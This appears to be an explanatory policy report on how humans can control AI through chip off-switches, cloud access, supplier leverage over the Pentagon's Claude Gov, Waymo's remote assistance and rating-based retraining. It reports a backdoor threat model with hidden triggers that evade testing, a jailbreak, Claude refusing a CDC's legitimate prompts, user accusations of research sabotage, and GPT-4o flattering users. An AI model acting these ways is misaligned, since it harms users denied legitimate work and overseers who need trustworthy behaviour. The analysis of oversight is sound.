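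This method is much closer to use than an off-switch. Ansari cites an estimate by Brass and Aarne that the system would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. The April paper rates the software version "near-term", but Nvidia has since put it into use. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs and uses server data and communication delays to assess whether they are at authorised sites, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

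But the cloud company has to install Fleet Intelligence, and a smuggler would leave it out. The software is therefore more useful for noticing that chips have disappeared from a known customer than for finding where they went. Huang (2026) acknowledges in his written testimony to the Senate, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, that "no company alone can stop smuggling."

A location check could stop a chip only if it controlled a licence, so that a chip that could not prove where it was would lose permission to run. Brass and Aarne call this region locking, and it needs the same missing hardware as the other switches.

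### Security, trust and abuse

Reber's objection that an off switch is also a target for attackers is serious. If a single private key controlled millions of chips, a thief who copied it could license smuggled ones, and an attacker who blocked renewals could shut down chips used by hospitals and banks along with everyone else's. Petrie and colleagues propose requiring all or most of a group of governments to approve a licence. They also recommend publishing the security processor's design so that outsiders can look for back doors. Both proposals are sensible, but Ansari points out that nobody has designed the shared approval system in detail. Requiring several governments to agree would also slow an emergency shutdown.

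Owners would have a strong reason to break the lock. A company trying to avoid fees or paperwork would mostly look for mistakes in the software, and Ansari thinks existing methods can deal with that. A well-funded criminal group could also attack the hardware, for instance by disturbing the chip's voltage as it checks a licence. Ansari doubts that Petrie's 40,000 transistors leave enough room for defences against such attacks. An alternative design puts all the checks in one processor inside a sealed case, which erases its secrets or destroys tiny fuses if someone opens it. This design is easier to protect, but all the checks depend on one component, and nobody has published how much it would reduce speed.

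Buyers also have to trust whoever controls the switch. China reacted as it did to the H20 without any proof that a switch existed, so a real one would probably drive many foreign customers to other suppliers. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which supporters often compare to chip controls, inspects nuclear sites with the consent of member states and cannot turn off a reactor remotely. Petrie and colleagues themselves consider fully automatic enforcement inside the chip unlikely, partly because countries would see it as a violation of their sovereignty. For this reason, Ansari rates remote disablement "speculative" politically, one step worse than its technical rating.

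The risk of abuse is the hardest of these objections to answer with engineering. A government could use a register of chips to find and silence critics, and large AI companies could lobby for licence rules that keep out smaller rivals or university researchers. Sharing control among governments helps if one of them behaves badly, but does little if they all want to abuse it in the same way. Location checks carry less of this risk, since a check can be anonymous and report only that a chip is in a permitted area.

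Trade associations argue, more practically, that companies should validate location checks "at a global deployment scale" before any law requires them. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the Chip Security Act, replies that this is a trap, because the associations oppose the deployment that would provide the evidence, and that prototypes already work on H100 chips. Nvidia's own roll-out has largely settled whether the checks work at scale for cloud companies that cooperate, but it has not shown how they would hold up against owners who want to cheat.

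### How quickly each form of control works

Governments and companies already have two other ways to use computing power as leverage, and neither needs new hardware.

| Form of control | Who can use it | Time to take effect | Effect on chips already in use | Rating by Ansari |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing to sell new chips | Exporting governments and chipmakers | Months to years | None | Currently deployable |
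| Ending a rental | Cloud company, or a government that can give it orders | Minutes to days | Halts the customer's system on those machines | Currently deployable |
| Switch inside the chip | Whoever issues the licences | About a minute to several weeks, depending on the licence | Would halt or slow them, but today's chips have no such switch | Requires R&D |

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The rules work as well as they do because so few companies can make these chips. TSMC in Taiwan dominates production, and the only other large manufacturers are Samsung and Intel. Like a halt to ASML's deliveries, export controls do not stop a chatbot already running. The controls may also become less effective over time. Ansari describes a model by Yoon and colleagues in which very strict controls push the rival country to develop its own chips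 faster, while weak ones allow constant evasion.

Cloud companies are much better placed to stop a particular system. They can suspend an account, reduce the number of chips it may use or refuse to run a model. The technical step takes minutes, and most of any delay comes from deciding to act or giving the notice a contract requires. Their billing records show how many chips a customer uses, how much power they draw and how much data they exchange, without anyone reading the customer's files. In one test, software using such signals distinguished AI training from other work with 95% accuracy. Nobody has systematically tested it on customers who disguise their work.

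American lawmakers have become interested in this kind of control because renting chips gets around export rules. In his opening remarks on December 3, Scott described reports that Chinese developers were using advanced American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Senators also questioned Huang about sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that faces questions about whether it diverted chips to China (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang denied that he had believed it was diverting any. The US Commerce Department has now issued rules on remote access to GPU servers, and Martin reports that Nvidia plans to apply them worldwide.

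A developer in China that rents a chip in a Malaysian data centre loses the use of it if the host closes the account, so the developer is easier to stop than if it had smuggled the same chip into China. But it can move to another host, or split its work among several cloud companies so that none of them sees the whole. Identity checks help only if the companies share what they learn and the government that wants to stop the customer has authority over those companies. The developer, the cloud company, the data centre and the chipmaker may each be in a different country.

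### What owning the chips changes

A cloud company can't cut off people who own their chips, because they rent nothing from it. Export controls can affect their next purchase, but not the machines they already have. Nvidia can put some pressure on a cloud company that owns Nvidia chips, because the company probably wants partner status and more chips later. It can't put the same pressure on someone who bought smuggled servers and never expected to deal with Nvidia.

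The gap is widest for a government with its own data centres. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a second paper from September, rates 20 ways of controlling models while they run, such as account checks, output filters, rate limits and suspending a customer. Commercial technology for 15 of them is already in use. Against a highly capable state that runs the model itself, the paper rates 17 as inadequate and the other three as partly effective. Most of these controls are part of a provider's platform, which a state running its own servers doesn't use.

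Even the three partial ratings may be generous. Rate limits received one on the assumption that the state would still need a commercial platform to reach a large scale, but a state with enough chips would not. The ratings are mostly one researcher's judgement, though a second rater checked the readiness grades of seven mechanisms and agreed exactly on five, differing by one step on the other two.

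A switch inside the chip could in principle disable chips held by such a state, because it would work wherever the chip was. The state's laboratories could probably defeat it on individual chips by opening them and altering their circuits. Ansari argues that doing this to thousands of chips would be too expensive, and that a spy who plants a flaw during design or manufacture is a more serious danger, because every chip from that production run would have it. A realistic aim is therefore hardware that shows inspectors when someone has tampered with it. This would help enforce a treaty but would not stop a state that had decided to break one.

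Chips already installed will also last a long time. At the 9% yearly failure rate assumed for the outage estimate, an owner who bought no replacements would still have about 69% of them after four years and about half after seven. Better software would make the remaining chips more useful. Ansari estimates that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by roughly a factor of three each year, so chips that take 90 days to train a model today could train an equally good one in about 30 days next year. The cost of running models at a given level of ability is falling even faster. A country cut off from new chips could therefore keep its AI systems running for years, and even improve them, while falling behind rivals with newer hardware.

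New chips with off switches would take a similar time to replace the old ones. Aarne, Fist and Withers estimated that development would take 18 months to four years, and that enough of the new chips would be in use four years after that. If chipmakers began at the end of 2026, this would happen between the middle of 2032 and the end of 2034. In the meantime, buyers who distrusted the switch could stock up on chips without one.

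## Claude in the Pentagon's classified networks and what its supplier can still control

A customer that runs an AI model on machines it controls may still depend on the company that trained the model. In 2026, the US military and Anthropic disputed the extent of that dependence in court. The military had installed Claude in its national security systems, and officials feared that Anthropic could switch Claude off or change its behaviour during an operation. Anthropic replied that it had no way to do either.

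### From a $200 million contract to a removal order

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (August 27, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what followed. In March 2025 the Pentagon (renamed the Department of War later that year) began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. It gets these models through Anthropic's partner companies. Anthropic obtained a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

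The terms of use banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which software picks a target and fires without a person deciding. In autumn 2025, while they were discussing a new military platform, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into all the department's AI contracts. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two bans. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that surveillance law did not account for what AI could do. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

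On February 24 Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept, or he would declare Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government shut a company out of defence contracts. He also warned that he might invoke the Defense Production Act to declare Claude essential to national security and force Anthropic to supply it without restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. Hegseth formally declared Anthropic a supply chain risk on March 3. Two or three days later (the two courts' dates differ), the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from its systems within 180 days.

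### Whether Anthropic could switch Claude off

The Pentagon's technical case came from a four-page memo by Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if it thought someone had crossed its red lines. He also feared biases or back doors that the Pentagon could not see, and "drift", meaning that the model would get worse as Anthropic introduced new data.

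Michael cited an incident in which an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. He wrote that this raised doubts about whether the company would "cause their software to stop working". According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3, and the contractor as Palantir. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding. Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that he had no objection to that use, and Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop it.

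Anthropic answered the memo with sworn statements from Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, and Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs its government business. They say that Anthropic has no access to the model after handing it to the Pentagon or a main contractor, so it cannot log in, change the model, shut it down or read what users type. Claude Gov includes a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the monitor can't block anything. The weights stay the same however long the model runs, so it cannot drift. To change its behaviour, Anthropic has to train a new model, and cloud providers and the Pentagon run their own security tests and evaluations before anyone may use it.

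The company's own employees made these statements, but the Pentagon could have had its technical staff contradict them and did not. By the time of the August ruling, its lawyers no longer claimed to have evidence that Anthropic could interfere with an installed model. They also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings outsiders can't inspect. The Pentagon had been auditing its copies of Claude for malicious changes and did not claim to have found any.

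The government's lawyers fell back on the argument that a future version might contain a hidden flaw. Without any remote access, a developer could train a model to behave normally in tests but stop working when a certain date or code word appeared in a prompt. Testers use prompts that resemble real military tasks, and they could easily miss a rare trigger. But any other developer could do the same, and there was no evidence that Anthropic had done this or planned to. The California court also pointed out that the Pentagon decides when to install a new version, so it could test it for as long as it liked.

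The Pentagon and the companies that host its systems could still halt Claude Gov, so a cloud provider is much better placed than Anthropic to do what Michael feared.

### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic filed two cases on March 9 because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. One is section 3252, a procurement law from 2010. It defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" it. The California court ruled in August that this definition covers hidden attacks, not a company openly insisting on its contract terms. It set the designation aside and found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a hearing beforehand.

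In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute argued that the ruling gave too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when an essential supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". Thayer had filed a brief supporting the government in the other case.

The other law is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which Congress worded more broadly. It covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design, operation or maintenance to deny or disrupt its function. Challenges under this law go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. In April the court refused to suspend the designation while it heard the case, although the judges called the questions "novel and difficult". On September 25 it ruled for the Pentagon,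 two to one.

In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, began with Anthropic's admission that it trains Claude not to do certain things. Those restrictions had already stopped the model more than once from performing tasks for government users. The dispute over the operation abroad then left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work "as needed and intended".

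The majority thought the 2018 law covered this even if Anthropic meant well. Bot Mutiny quotes Katsas' view that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Katsas did not need to find that Anthropic had a remote switch, because he was considering the next version of Claude. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber."

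He had made the same argument at the hearing in May. According to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), he said it hardly mattered whether the judges considered the current model or the one everyone would need in three months, because AI by then would be "totally different from the AI of today."

The law also required Hegseth to decide that no milder measure was reasonably available. The majority accepted that he could break with Anthropic completely, because investigating how each main contractor used Claude would be slow and uncertain. It also rejected Anthropic's free-speech claim. Katsas noted that the Pentagon had tolerated the company's campaigning for years and acted only when contract talks collapsed, in a passage reproduced in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026).

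Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and concluded that it meant deliberate, deceptive subversion. In her view, Congress did not intend the law to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government disliked. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the Secretary's terms or risk the same label. Since she thought the law did not authorise the Pentagon's action, she did not need to decide the free-speech claim.

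The two courts hardly disagreed about how Claude works. The California judge gave most weight to the installed copy, which Anthropic could not access, and the Washington majority to versions Anthropic had not yet trained. Katsas was right that a customer who needs regular upgrades depends on the company that makes them. But a bad upgrade is much less dangerous than a remote switch, because the Pentagon can test a new version and keep the old one if it doesn't like the results. Katsas's reading of the law also has no obvious limit, since other leading developers train their models to refuse some tasks.

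On October 13, Anthropic made a similar point when it asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), it argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over every contractor, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress had described the threats it was worried about.

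On November 20, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had overturned rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November, according to *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, an entry in Clearinghouse's database of lawsuits. The Pentagon's exclusion of Claude under the 2018 law stands for now.

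### What the supplier keeps and what it gives up

The evidence from both cases shows the ways an installed copy of Claude Gov can be influenced and who controls each one.

| Lever | Who holds it after installation | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | Anthropic | Makes a use a breach of contract, but can't block it |
| Trained refusals | Nobody, until there is a new version | Block some tasks in every copy |
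| New versions | Anthropic offers them; the Pentagon decides whether to install them | Withholding them lets the system age |
| Support | Anthropic | Without it, unwanted refusals and other faults may remain |
| Halting the model | The Pentagon and its hosts | Stops the system at once |
| Reading prompts | The Pentagon and its contractors | Reveals how people use the model |
| Silent changes | Nobody at Anthropic | Any change needs a new model, and the Pentagon tests it first |

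Much of the dispute was about contract terms, which are separate from the refusals a model learns in training. The bans on surveillance and autonomous warfare were promises by the Pentagon, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them or seeing whether they were kept. If Anthropic had signed the "all lawful uses" clause in February, the installed model would have behaved the same way and kept any refusals it had learned. A new supplier that accepts the clause could therefore still deliver a model that refuses some lawful requests.

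Trained refusals did cause trouble for one government customer, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). In 2025 the ordinary commercial Claude refused some of the agency's prompts. The court did not describe them, but Anthropic trains Claude not to help make biological weapons, and questions about dangerous germs might look suspicious. Anthropic worked with the CDC and outside partners to fix the problem, and the court found no sign that the agency was dissatisfied with the result. The case supports the majority's point that a developer's safety choices can get in the way of legitimate work. It also shows the value of support, since a customer on bad terms with its supplier might have had to live with the refusals.

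A developer can also deliberately make a new version worse at something. In November 2026 an Anthropic spokesman said the company had limited some of Claude Fable 5.2's AI research skills during training, including "kernel work", or writing the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently. *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* (Pearl, 2026) reports that some users had accused Claude of sabotaging their research, while the company denied weakening Claude's answers at the time of use. Fable 5.2 is a commercial model, and there is no evidence of similar limits in Claude Gov. But this is the kind of change Katsas had in mind, and a customer who wanted the new version's other improvements would have to accept it, while a customer running an older copy on its own machines would be unaffected.

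Anthropic can't use any of the controls it keeps to halt an operation already under way. If the company withdrew completely, Claude Gov would keep working and slowly fall behind newer models. Anthropic has much more influence when a contract comes up for renewal or the Pentagon wants the latest version, but in those cases the Pentagon has time to look for another supplier.

### Why leaving took months

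On February 27, within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal to provide the Pentagon with AI. Even with a new supplier, the Pentagon gave itself about six months to remove Claude.

Civilian agencies moved much faster. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude on the day of Trump's order, and Claude was gone from the Treasury's systems by the end of the following week. Other agencies blocked it at their firewalls or took it off internal websites. These steps were quick but didn't provide a replacement, and on March 2 the health department was still telling its staff to work out what depended on Claude and identify alternatives.

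The Pentagon had a harder job because contractors had built Claude into the products and services they sold it. Somebody had to find each use, choose another model, adapt the software and test the result. The contractors also had to work out what the ban covered. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a law firm's account of the California case, reports that government lawyers assured the judge that contractors could keep using Claude for non-military work, and that the section 3252 designation would not stop them from using it under a general licence to write software for the Pentagon.

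The 180 days ran out at the beginning of September. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) described the appeals court's September 25 ruling as allowing the Pentagon to "continue to remove" Claude. The lawsuits may have contributed to the delay along with the technical work, since the California court had blocked one of the two designations in March.

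The government clearly expected to need Anthropic's help during the changeover. When Hegseth announced the ban, he demanded that the company keep providing its services for up to six months. Trump threatened it with civil and criminal consequences if it was not "helpful". Anthropic's lawyers pointed out that calling the company a security risk contradicted requiring its product. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the determination, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

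In April Anthropic announced its next model, Mythos, which it was offering for defensive cybersecurity work. News reports cited in the California ruling said that the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had begun to deploy it. The reported deployment supports Katsas' view that the government can't be content with an old copy. It also makes it harder to believe that officials considered Anthropic a likely saboteur.

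Anthropic also depended on the government, mostly for money. It estimated that the full set of bans, including Hegseth's order that no military contractor do business with it, would cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026 alone. The government's lawyers later conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for that order. Anthropic had a lot to lose by refusing the new terms, and the copies the Pentagon had already installed gave it no leverage. The threat to stop supplying future versions did not win it the contract either, because the Pentagon could turn to other developers.

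### When the supplier runs the machines

Anthropic has far more control over its hosted models. On June 12, 2026, it shut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models it had just released. Techdirt's *Claude stories* attributes the decision to export controls that the Trump administration had imposed on the models after somebody found a jailbreak, a way to get around their safety restrictions. Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, had alerted the government.

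Only companies that Anthropic had vetted could use Mythos 5, while anyone could use Fable 5. Both groups lost access at once, and neither had a copy of the weights. They were in the same position as chatbot users when a developer retires an old model, except that they had no warning.

The June shutdown gave the government the kind of remote switch it had accused Anthropic of having over Claude Gov, because it could pressure the developer to stop the models. The same pressure would not have stopped a copy of Claude already installed in a military network, because Anthropic had no way to reach it. The government would have had to order its own staff or the company hosting the system to stop it.

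## Waymo's robotaxis in the San Francisco blackout and their need for live human help

Waymo, Google's sister company for robotaxis, runs its driving software on computers inside each car, so a Waymo can steer and brake without a data centre, much as the Pentagon's copies of Claude can answer without Anthropic. But the car also sends questions to human staff as it drives, and during a power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, the staff couldn't answer fast enough. Robotaxis stopped at junctions across the city, and some got in the way of firefighters and an ambulance.

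### How a robotaxi gets help from a person

Waymo described remote assistance, its system for giving its cars live human help, in a February 17, 2026 letter to Senator Edward Markey. The car's software sends a request when it encounters something ambiguous, sometimes even when it could continue without an answer. The system routes the request to an available staff member, called an agent, with the right training. The agent answers, usually within seconds, then returns to a common pool to wait for the next request rather than watching a particular car. Some requests only involve checking whether a car is clean or empty, while for others the agent suggests a path around an obstacle. Most of the time, the car resolves the question before anyone replies.

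Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, told Markey that its staff can see and hear what the car's sensors pick up and see what the car is about to do. Waymo's agents give advice, and the car's software decides whether to follow it. In one video that Waymo cites, the car waits to take a suggested route because a cyclist is about to cross it. Specially trained Waymo agents also have a tool that can move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but by February nobody had used it outside training.

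Other companies draw the line in different places. The table includes Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks and also answered Markey's questions.

| Company | Can staff drive the vehicle? | Where staff work | If no help arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | No, apart from the 2 mph tool | Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines | Pulls over if the link fails; may wait in the road if staff are busy |
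| Tesla | As a last resort, at up to 10 mph | Texas and California | Designed to drive without help |
| Zoox | No | United States | Can pull over by itself |
| Aurora | No | Texas and Pennsylvania | Makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway |

A Waymo car that loses contact with staff can keep driving until it finds a suitable place to pull over. But if the connection works and all the staff are busy, a car that needs help at a dark traffic light waits where it is, so a long queue for help can block a street more than a lost connection can.

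Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* (2026) that regulators should ask whether the car and its remote helper are safe together, instead of focusing on the companies' distinction between advising and driving. The blackout supports his argument, since the cars waited as Waymo had designed them to and still blocked the streets.

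### The evening of December 20

A fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights began to go out around noon. Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars may also ask a human agent to confirm that it is safe to cross. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution in its early days, and they had worked well enough in smaller outages. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday.

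In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services that use driverless cars, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. The company noticed no serious trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level, and answers slowed.

Waymo's public accounts don't give the number of requests or the length of the wait, but a made-up example shows how quickly such a queue can grow. If 20 agents each take 30 seconds to answer a request, they clear 40 a minute. If 50 requests arrive every minute, the backlog grows by ten a minute. After ten minutes, 100 cars are waiting, and the last in line will wait two and a half minutes while traffic builds up behind it.

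Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some stalled robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have to free particular cars first. That is hard to do if the system treats every request for help separately.

Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area, or nearly two per car. The count includes stops at dark traffic lights, but also stops caused by ordinary traffic jams and other drivers. After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the other cars, and *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's account of a later hearing, reports at least 63 manual retrievals.

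*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) identifies 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, Waymos blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle was stuck for 41 minutes. Firefighters who reached the burning substation at 2:20 p.m., well before the surge in requests, had to move a Waymo to make room for more fire engines. After 5 p.m., a stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent most of the calls on hold, including one that lasted 53 minutes.

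These figures probably miss many incidents, because city staff were too busy to record them all. Human drivers were stuck at the same dark traffic lights, and the figures don't separate out the disruption that would have happened without robotaxis.

At 5:46 p.m. Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive about the blocked fire crew, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55, had its cars pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves. It had already started recalling some at about 3 p.m. because its own buildings had lost power. Clearing the cars off the streets took hours, and the city received the most reports between 6 and 8 p.m., after the suspension. Service resumed the next day except where the power was still out.

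### Seventy people for 3,000 cars

Senator Markey got Waymo to disclose how many people remotely assist its cars. At a Senate hearing on February 4, 2026, Waymo's chief safety officer revealed that some of its agents worked in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Two weeks later, the company told Markey that it had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of over 3,000 cars, or roughly one agent for every 43 cars. About half of the agents are in the Philippines. The rest, including the whole team that deals with collisions and the police, are in the United States.

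Waymo's cars were then driving more than four million miles a week. Keeping 70 agents on duty around the clock takes 11,760 hours of work a week, so the cars drove about 340 miles for each hour an agent worked. A taxi driver averaging 15 miles an hour in city traffic would need almost 23 hours to drive that far. The comparison leaves out the mechanics, cleaners and others who look after the cars, but it shows how little live help the driving itself requires on a normal day.

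Waymo's fleet had grown to 4,000 to 4,500 cars by October 2026, according to *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026). If 70 agents were still on duty, each would have had about 57 to 64 cars, but Waymo may well have hired more agents. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that at a city hearing in March, Waymo's representative could not say how many extra staff the company had taken on for surges.

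How often a car requests help is more important. Waymo told Markey that requests per mile had fallen "materially" and would keep falling, but it withheld the numbers as trade secrets. The published totals are little help in estimating the rate. If every agent spent the whole shift answering 30-second requests, each would handle 120 an hour, which works out to one request for every 2.8 miles driven. Agents must have some idle time, so the true rate of answered requests is probably lower, but it could be one every ten miles or one every thousand.

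A fall in the average number of help requests per mile would not necessarily make the fleet safer in an emergency, because Waymo expects to adjust its staffing as requests become rarer. If it needed a tenth as many requests per mile and cut its staff to match, ordinary days would go as smoothly as before, but far fewer people would be available when hundreds of cars met the same unfamiliar problem at once. Waymo has therefore tried to prevent such surges. It can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars enough context to cross dark junctions with fewer requests for help. An internal alert also warns staff when such requests suddenly rise.

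These changes should help in the next blackout but would help less in an earthquake, which could damage roads, start fires and cut phone networks all at once. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman argues that regulators should demand proof that the cars could handle an earthquake.

### Taking away the permit

California can also stop robotaxis by withdrawing permission to operate them, as it did with Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, in 2023. On October 2, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. On October 24, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended the company's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented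 safety information. Cruise halted its driverless cars nationwide two days later. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

The DMV used the same power more narrowly against Waymo in November 2026. On November 5, three Waymos drove into a closed construction zone on a freeway, months after similar incidents had led to restrictions. On November 11, the DMV banned the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard", according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the DMV has no authority. Rides on ordinary streets continued.

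A permit gives regulators much better control than a shortage of staff does. They can ban one kind of road and leave the rest of the service running, and the company can bring its cars in while its agents are still at work. But the DMV took six days to act against Waymo and 22 days to act against Cruise, and neither order would have cleared a street for an ambulance. Permits also work only if the company obeys. Waymo and Cruise had expensive fleets, local depots and other states' regulators to worry about, and both went further than California required.

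Newer California rules for emergencies require companies to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds and let officials order cars to leave or avoid an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. If Waymo had met the 30-second requirement in December 2025, dispatchers would not have spent so long on hold, but a car stuck in a traffic jam still could not have left an area within two minutes.

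### When stopping is dangerous

People can't safely stop a robotaxi fleet by refusing to help it. If all of Waymo's agents walked out, the cars would stop one by one, each driving normally until it met a situation it couldn't resolve. This would usually happen where a stationary car does the most harm, such as at a junction, at a building site or in a street full of fire engines. The passengers would still be inside, and Waymo would have to send people to collect the cars.

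Cutting the link would be somewhat safer than leaving it open with nobody answering, because the cars could look for a place to pull over. But roadside space may be scarce when hundreds of cars are looking for it at once, and pulling over can also go wrong, as the Cruise crash showed. A car that stops in the middle of a junction is an obstacle for everyone, unlike a chatbot that stops in the middle of an answer, which only keeps its user waiting.

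The safest way to halt the fleet is to stop sending cars out and keep the agents working until the last car is parked. Waymo came closer to this when a storm flooded San Francisco on November 18, 2026. It reduced its fleet in advance and paused service at around 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service* (2026). *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that several cars still caused traffic jams on flooded streets.

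Only Waymo's managers can carry out such a halt, because they control both the cars and the staff. An individual agent has little leverage, since the system passes an unanswered request to someone else. The contractors that supervise the Philippine agents have more. If both Philippine sites shut down, Waymo would be left with about 35 agents, or one for every 86 cars in its February fleet. The company says that work would automatically move to its other sites and that it could call in more staff, which would probably be enough on a quiet day. On an evening like December 20, the shortage would leave more cars stalled on the streets, so the contractors could disrupt the service but not stop it safely.

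### Driving without the link

A robotaxi that carries its own model and computers could already drive for a while without its remote link. Zoox told Markey that its cars can operate fully without a connection, and Tesla made a similar claim about driving without help. But pulling over safely is much easier than giving rides all day, and neither company published test results for a fleet operating for days without remote human help.

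Some of the dependence is also a choice. Waymo's cars waited at dark lights because the company required them to get confirmation, much as a programmer may require a software agent to ask before it deletes files. Waymo could instead let a car proceed after 30 seconds without an answer. It would have fewer stalled cars and need fewer remote staff, at the risk of more cars crossing when they shouldn't. The remaining requests would be harder to remove because they come from situations the car can't work out, such as a blocked lane with no obvious way around. Without remote staff, a fleet would have to leave some cars in such places until a person arrived, and it would still need people to charge, clean and repair the rest.

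## GPT-4o and the part played by retraining and human ratings

People who rate a chatbot's answers affect it much more slowly than Waymo's remote staff, who can affect what a car does within seconds. The developer has to train and release a new version of the chatbot before the ratings change anything. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI had launched in May 2024, made the model flatter people. The update had been trained partly on users' ratings, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company later removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, brought it back for paying subscribers, and removed it again in early 2026.

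### How ratings change a model

Chatbots start as base models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. A base model asked for advice may reply with more questions of the same kind, since a text could plausibly continue that way too. Developers therefore fine-tune it on examples of good answers. People write some of these examples and existing models write others, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the longer of the company's two post-mortems on the faulty update.

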